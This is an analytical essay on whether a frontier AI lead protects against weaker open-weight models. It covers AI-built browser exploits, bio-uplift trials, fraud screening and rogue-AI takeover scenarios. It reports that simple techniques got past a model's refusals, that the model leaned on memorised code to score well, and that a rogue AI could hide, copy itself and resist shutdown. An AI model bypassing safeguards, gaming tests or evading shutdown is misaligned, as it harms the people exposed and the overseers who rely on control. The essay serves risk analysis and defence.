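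GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse. The model refused direct requests to attack remote systems, but simple techniques got around its refusals in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models. Antipov reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to make a version that never refused and was almost as capable as the original.

Irregular's tests showed clearer limits. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

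Irregular also found that some high scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do against private code it has never seen. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what someone has changed. Real attackers could benefit from such memories too, since much of the world runs on open-source software.

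### How low is the threshold?

AISLE reported that small open-weight models can recognize some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If so, systems well behind GLM-5.3 may already be dangerous.

To be useful on a large program, a model also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them with serious flaws, and a small model flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 10% of the sound ones. It produces about 1,000 reports, of which nine are right. An attacker would need another way to identify those nine. Even a correct report may show little understanding of the flaw, as Sanfilippo found with OpenBSD.

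An attacker also has to turn the flaw into an exploit. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, for example by crashing the program. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of V8's internal protections. AISLE's result therefore suggests that small models could help defenders, who can fix a flaw without exploiting it. It is weaker evidence that small models let attackers do what Mythos Preview can.

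### Six versions of Firefox

ExploitBench uses old flaws, so it can't show whether a trailing model can exploit software whose developer keeps it up to date. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and Mozilla's Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to users. Attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw, which remains in users' browsers until the update arrives. Security researchers call the period between publication and update the patch gap.

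The researchers tested GLM-5.3 on the six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. For each version, they gave it some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release, and told it to make a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It then worked without help for up to 48 hours per attempt.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute per version. None of the companies that provided the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

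In total, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and trying out its approach. An attacker would need some preparation too, but could spread the cost over many attacks. At $1,000 a version, attacking every weekly release for a year would cost $52,000, so even with $100,000 of preparation the total would be about $150,000. An exploit ready within 12 to 48 hours of one release would leave the attacker five to six and a half days to use it before the next.

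Those figures hold only if the attacks keep working, which they may not. Against the most recent versions, every attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 found it again in each attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full report. Several of the six successes therefore relied on the same flaw, so they aren't six independent break-ins. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers expect similar attacks to be much harder now, but they haven't tested that.

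The result still counts against the idea that a better model's repairs will keep out a weaker model. Months earlier, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox 150. In the experiment, GLM-5.3, the slightly weaker model, successfully attacked versions 156 to 158. Mozilla's search had evidently missed at least one flaw that the weaker model could find.

Published fixes also gave GLM-5.3 help it wouldn't have had if it had searched for flaws from scratch. The more flaws defenders fix in public, the more information attackers get during the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, release them faster, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. KIberblick reports that the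 researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

Private code may not be much safer. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out fixes from finished Windows programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

### Why did Chrome hold?

Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome and got no comparable result. The contrast matters because Google, which develops Chrome, is the kind of well-equipped defender the hopeful view relies on. If the attacks failed because Chrome is better defended, then a defender with enough money and skill can keep its software beyond the reach of a trailing system. Otherwise, Chrome may be safe only until a slightly better model comes out.

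Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might have succeeded, so they don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safer. They mention that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days after they published, may be stronger at this kind of work.

The difference may also be partly due to chance. Several of the Firefox attacks depended on one unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 happened to be able to exploit. If Chrome had no such flaw during those weeks, it would have looked much more secure than Firefox even if the two were about equally secure over a year. Chrome may also have more layers of protection that an attacker must defeat in sequence. If GLM-5.3 can get past each layer half the time, it gets past two layers in 25% of attempts and five in about 3%.

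The money spent on Chrome gives only a rough upper limit on the chance of success. If all of it had gone to separate attempts at $1,000 each, 100 failures would suggest a success rate below about 3% per attempt. But some of the money may have gone to preparation, and repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons.

In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could exploit some old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, although a full attack on the browser must also get past other protections. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, built a working Chrome exploit after a researcher told it about two flaws that were already public. Antipov reports that this took eight hours, $20.40 of compute and about 20 minutes of a person's attention. People who haven't installed Chrome's latest patches may be at risk from a model that failed against the current version.

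Three further experiments would help explain the contrast. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro against the same versions of Chrome with the same budget would show whether GLM-5.3 had only narrowly failed. A frontier model could be given the same test. If it also failed, Chrome's defenses would be the likely explanation, while a success would suggest that open-weight models might manage the attack within months unless Google improved the browser first. Testing GLM-5.3 against Firefox 159 and later versions would show whether an unchanged model becomes less effective as defenders repair the browser.

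### What harm has followed?

These experiments show what GLM-5.3 can do for researchers who have time, money and a controlled environment. There is much less evidence of real-world harm. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use weren't very good. An expert quoted in the article said attackers wanted to use AI on a massive scale but did not yet have the skill. The article predates both GLM-5.3 and the Black October attacks, but investigators have not tied most of those attacks to an open-weight model.

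Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos Preview would have been "fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would accelerate existing trouble rather than introduce a new kind of danger. He also argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction that the current models would cripple important computer systems.

Lambert disagreed with three strongly worded warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that if abilities like Mythos Preview's spread, the consequences could be severe for economies, public safety and national security. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction the most reasonable of the three,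 and wrote in his October reassessment that the chaos had so far mainly affected people who run large digital services.

Wiblin and Anthropic don't say how soon the harm they warn about would come, so a month or two without a disaster doesn't refute them. The defenders' head start also makes the warnings hard to check. Lambert's strongest point is still that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Even a criminal who got people to visit a page like Epoch AI's would have to make money from the stolen files.

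A trailing model can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, though a critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

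Lambert's reassessment also distinguished between two outcomes that people often call by the same name: technology companies having to work much harder to keep their customers safe, and public infrastructure no longer working. Black October looked like the first. GLM-5.3's success against Firefox makes the second easier to imagine for systems that take months to update, but Epoch AI did not test any such systems.

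## Does a more capable defender win outside computer security?

Mozilla can remove a flaw from most copies of Firefox within days of writing a fix, because the browser updates itself. Few other defenders can act that fast, and no equivalent automatic update can protect people from a new virus or a convincing lie. How much a capability lead protects people therefore depends on what the attacker must achieve, what the defender must do, and which of those steps a better model speeds up.

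### Designing a cure and delivering it

Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a dangerous pathogen and a way to release it, and the pathogen then spreads by itself. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, and then design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, makes the same comparison between a virus, which copies itself, and a vaccine, which takes a lot of effort to produce and distribute.

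In a disease outbreak, a better model mainly speeds up identification and vaccine design. Suppose design takes 30 days, testing 60, and manufacture and delivery 150. A model that designs ten times faster saves 27 of the 240 days, or 11%. If cases double every week, 27 days is almost four doublings, so the saving could matter a lot while the outbreak is still growing. But ten cases that kept doubling weekly would pass five billion in 29 weeks, and the faster vaccine would still take about 30 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down before reaching that size, but the vaccine would still arrive after most of the harm. Faster design helps much more if something else slows the spread first.

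In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count biology among the technologies that favor attackers, for much the same reasons, and add that many viruses still have no cure. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees an asymmetry but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defense. AI might do this by shortening the later steps, for example by helping many small factories produce a treatment locally.

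### How much does AI help a novice?

An attacker has physical work to do too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps with such work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques.

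Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they usually got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

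The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The study by Hong and colleagues gives limited information about later systems. Some of the participants' difficulties were practical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also made frequent technical errors, which better models may avoid. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied a working laboratory and its materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the successful participants hadn't shown that they could do everything alone.

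Newer evidence is mixed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that AI so far helps mainly with digital work. They cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. They also cite an argument that other researchers overestimate how hard the practical skills are to acquire.

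Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3 to write a plan. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

If practical lab work remains the main obstacle, neither leading nor trailing AI systems will help a novice much. If better models or automated laboratories remove that obstacle, any system good enough becomes dangerous, as Byrnes argues, however far ahead the leader is. Defenders could still control physical supplies, for example by having DNA manufacturers check their customers and orders.

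### Protection against any pathogen

Some defenses against disease work even when no one knows which pathogen is coming. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes several in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light can clean indoor air. Sensors could detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, and automatic tests could tell people within hours that they are infected.

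Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defenses push this number below 1. As an illustration, Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce it fourfold, fast testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. That would be just about enough to stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases, for which the number is usually estimated at 12 to 18.

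The calculation assumes that people use the defenses nearly everywhere. If each defense independently covered only half of the situations in which people infect one another, together they would cut transmission about 2.9-fold. That would stop a disease in which each infected person infects 2.5 others, but not measles.

A lead in AI contributes little to these defenses once they are in place. Air filters and the protective equipment that Toner wants governments to stockpile work as well against a pathogen designed with the best model as against one designed with an older model. Detection depends more on capability, because software has to recognize that an unfamiliar genetic sequence is a threat. But most of the work is buying, installing and maintaining equipment in millions of buildings. That would probably take years, so a lag of a few months is far too short unless the work starts well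 before the threat appears.

### Persuasion and fraud

A fraudster needs only a few victims among a very large number of people, while someone who wants to swing an election has to change many more minds. In both cases, the defender has to recognize the manipulation in time and persuade people to heed the warning. AI makes the attacker's messages cheaper to produce and more personal, but it can also screen messages for the defender. A company can deliver better screening in a software update, so production and delivery are much smaller obstacles than for a vaccine.

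Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and checks what they read. A very persuasive AI would then have to persuade a person assisted by a slightly weaker AI, rather than a person alone. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early example. He also thinks protecting politicians, officials and a few other decision-makers might be enough in a short crisis.

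Buterin assumes that the defender has the weaker AI. If he is right that a weaker AI could still protect people, a frontier developer defending them against a trailing system should have an easier job. But he cites only small pilot projects, not tests of how well the idea works. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a July 2025 comparison of several types of threat, leaves open whether defensive AI can reliably counter manipulation, whether AI can overcome people's strong convictions, and whether truth tends to win when both sides can mass-produce arguments.

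There is some indirect evidence that a stronger model helps with detection. In the experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, which involved reconstructing past break-ins from company records, a better model helped much more than a bigger budget. Searching messages for fraud may be similar, but the experiment didn't test it.

A direct test would mix fraudulent messages written by weaker models with genuine ones and measure how well models of different strengths tell them apart. It would also need to count false alarms, because people ignore warnings that are usually wrong. If one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, a filter that catches nearly all the fraud but flags 1% of genuine messages raises about ten false alarms for every correct one. A better filter that flags only 0.1% of genuine messages raises about one false alarm for every correct one.

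Even a very good filter may not stop an attacker who can send enough messages. *Can AI quantity beat AI quality* compares a thief who runs many simple AIs with one who runs a single advanced AI. If N simple AIs each have a chance p of stealing one coin, they steal N × p coins on average. An advanced AI with a chance q of stealing C coins steals C × q coins on average.

Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of earning $1,000. The expected income is $10,000. A filter that blocks 99% of the messages reduces this to $100, but the fraudster can make up the loss by sending 100 times as many. Whether that pays depends on the cost of sending them. The filter makes fraud more expensive, but defenders can't permanently fix a finite backlog of flaws, as they can with old software, because a trick that fails on one person can still work on the next.

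### A small system acting on its own

If a small group loses control of a human-level system, or tells it to survive and spread, one argument for optimism is that the system would be badly outmatched. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous because they might come to outnumber people and control more resources. A small group's system would start with neither advantage. The frontier developer would have better models and far more copies, and could work openly with governments, banks and data center owners.

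Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" extends this argument. As *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* explains it, if developers can make AIs that reliably serve people, those AIs can compete for control as hard as any rogue AI. The outcome should then depend mostly on which side has more resources.

But a system whose only goal is destruction doesn't need to win a contest for resources. Defenders can copy its methods of making money or finding allies, but starting a pandemic of their own wouldn't protect anyone from the one it started. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing one capable system without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early AI agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but they think a much more capable system could copy itself to many data centers, steal money to pay for larger projects, and eventually use biological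 weapons.

Someone who expects such an attack might want to act first and stop others from building dangerous AI. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* considers when that would be necessary. The case for acting first depends partly on attack being easier than defense, and partly on intelligence mattering more than material resources. If intelligence does matter more, a small trailing system is worse off, because the frontier developer has the more intelligent AI as well as more resources. The small system's best chance is therefore an attack that takes few resources to start and is much easier to carry out than to stop.

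It could also hide while it gathered resources. If it began with a thousandth of the leader's compute and doubled that amount every month, it would reach the leader's current level in about ten months. Defenders might stop it before then, but only if they knew it existed.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which participants responded to a rogue AI by shutting down AI internationally. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The participants largely agreed that they had lost. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them. The exercise is weak evidence about what would really happen, because it reflects what its organizers and players believe about AI, but it illustrates how a general shutdown could take away defenders' capability lead.

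Shutting down one widely copied system could be just as difficult. Vox notes that ordinary models already run in several data centers, and that stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, examines this option, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and specialized AI tools to use against the rogue system. Being ahead in AI would help mainly with the specialized tools. An internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse would also damage systems that people need, such as hospitals' computers and communications.

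Defenders also need to know who is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack was a key need because it would affect how other countries responded.

Another approach is to build defenses that remain secure against an attacker of any intelligence. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* proposes basing them on limits that even a superintelligence can't overcome, such as how much computation a problem requires. With encryption, for example, being smarter doesn't help an attacker guess a long random key if there is no mathematical shortcut. But people can still give the key away, and the article treats them as a possible route around such defenses.

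*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that successful defenses of this kind would also protect against open-source AI. They would also protect against systems that small groups trained themselves.

### Would the second-best AI be good enough?

Buterin argues more broadly that powerful AI would improve defenses as well as attacks. He is responding to *AI 2027*, in which one scenario ends with the leading AI killing nearly everyone. He thinks the scenario gives that AI extraordinary powers while leaving everyone else's defenses almost unchanged. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's homes. Like Clinton, he expects developers to find nearly all serious software flaws before release.

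Buterin argues that even if these defenses were imperfect, a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot of power to lose. His argument holds only if the hostile AI doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, can't disable everyone's defenses by hacking them, and doesn't persuade people that defense is unnecessary.

In Buterin's scenario, the leading AI attacks and the second-best AI defends. The cheap-AGI problem reverses these roles, which seems to make the frontier developer's job easier because it would defend with the better system. But Buterin's defenders have several years of very fast technological progress to install their equipment. If a small group gained a dangerous system within weeks of the leader, most buildings would still have the air filters they have today. Deterrence might fail too, because a small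 group or system that wants destruction may have little to lose.

Buterin also disagrees that a large lead makes the world safer. He thinks defense is unrealistic mainly when one AI is so far ahead that nobody else can resist it, so he wants capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. In his view, the frontier developer's lead protects people only as long as its system remains safe and its owners use it well.

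Hendrycks and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they would let a technology spread if it favors defense, but restrict it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in the second category. They include infrastructure attacks because power and water systems, unlike Chrome, can go unpatched for years.

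Part of the disagreement is about timing. Buterin describes what defenders could achieve after AI has helped them rebuild software and buildings, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems as they are now. Both could be right, in which case the danger would be greatest during the transition.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments track advanced AI chips and that companies protect model weights and block malicious requests. If training were cheap, none of these restrictions would stop a group that trained its own system on gaming graphics cards. The case for preparing defenses would therefore be stronger, even for someone who would prefer to restrict access.

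*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates each field separately and describes its ratings as speculative. It rates biology as strongly favoring the attacker and hacking as moderately favoring the attacker. It rates persuasion as uncertain, and physical defense, such as stopping drones, as dependent on the circumstances.

According to the same analysis, defenders can lose everything by losing in one field, if success in that field is enough for an AI to take over. Suppose an attacker could succeed through any of five independent routes, and defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each one. Their chance of blocking all five is about 77%. Adding layers of defense to one route doesn't protect the others, so a developer with a large lead in hacking could leave people exposed if it neglected biology.

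Defenders also have to obey the law, as *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes. A private company generally can't enter another group's computers just because it suspects a dangerous system is running there. The police may have to wait until somebody commits a crime. A more capable model could help the company find the suspicious system sooner, but the company still wouldn't have permission to stop it.

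| Threat | Main bottleneck in defense | How much a capability lead helps |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Installing fixes on machines that rarely update | A lot for software that updates itself, little for neglected devices |
| Biological attacks | Making and delivering treatments, and equipping buildings in advance | Somewhat, through faster detection and design |
| Fraud and mass persuasion | Getting good screening to people and having them trust it | Probably useful for detection, but the effect on victims is uncertain |
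| Self-directed AI that seeks power | Finding hidden copies before they gain resources | Potentially a lot, if defenders act early |
| Self-directed AI that attempts one destructive act | Blocking every route to catastrophe | Little, unless defenders use the lead to prepare |
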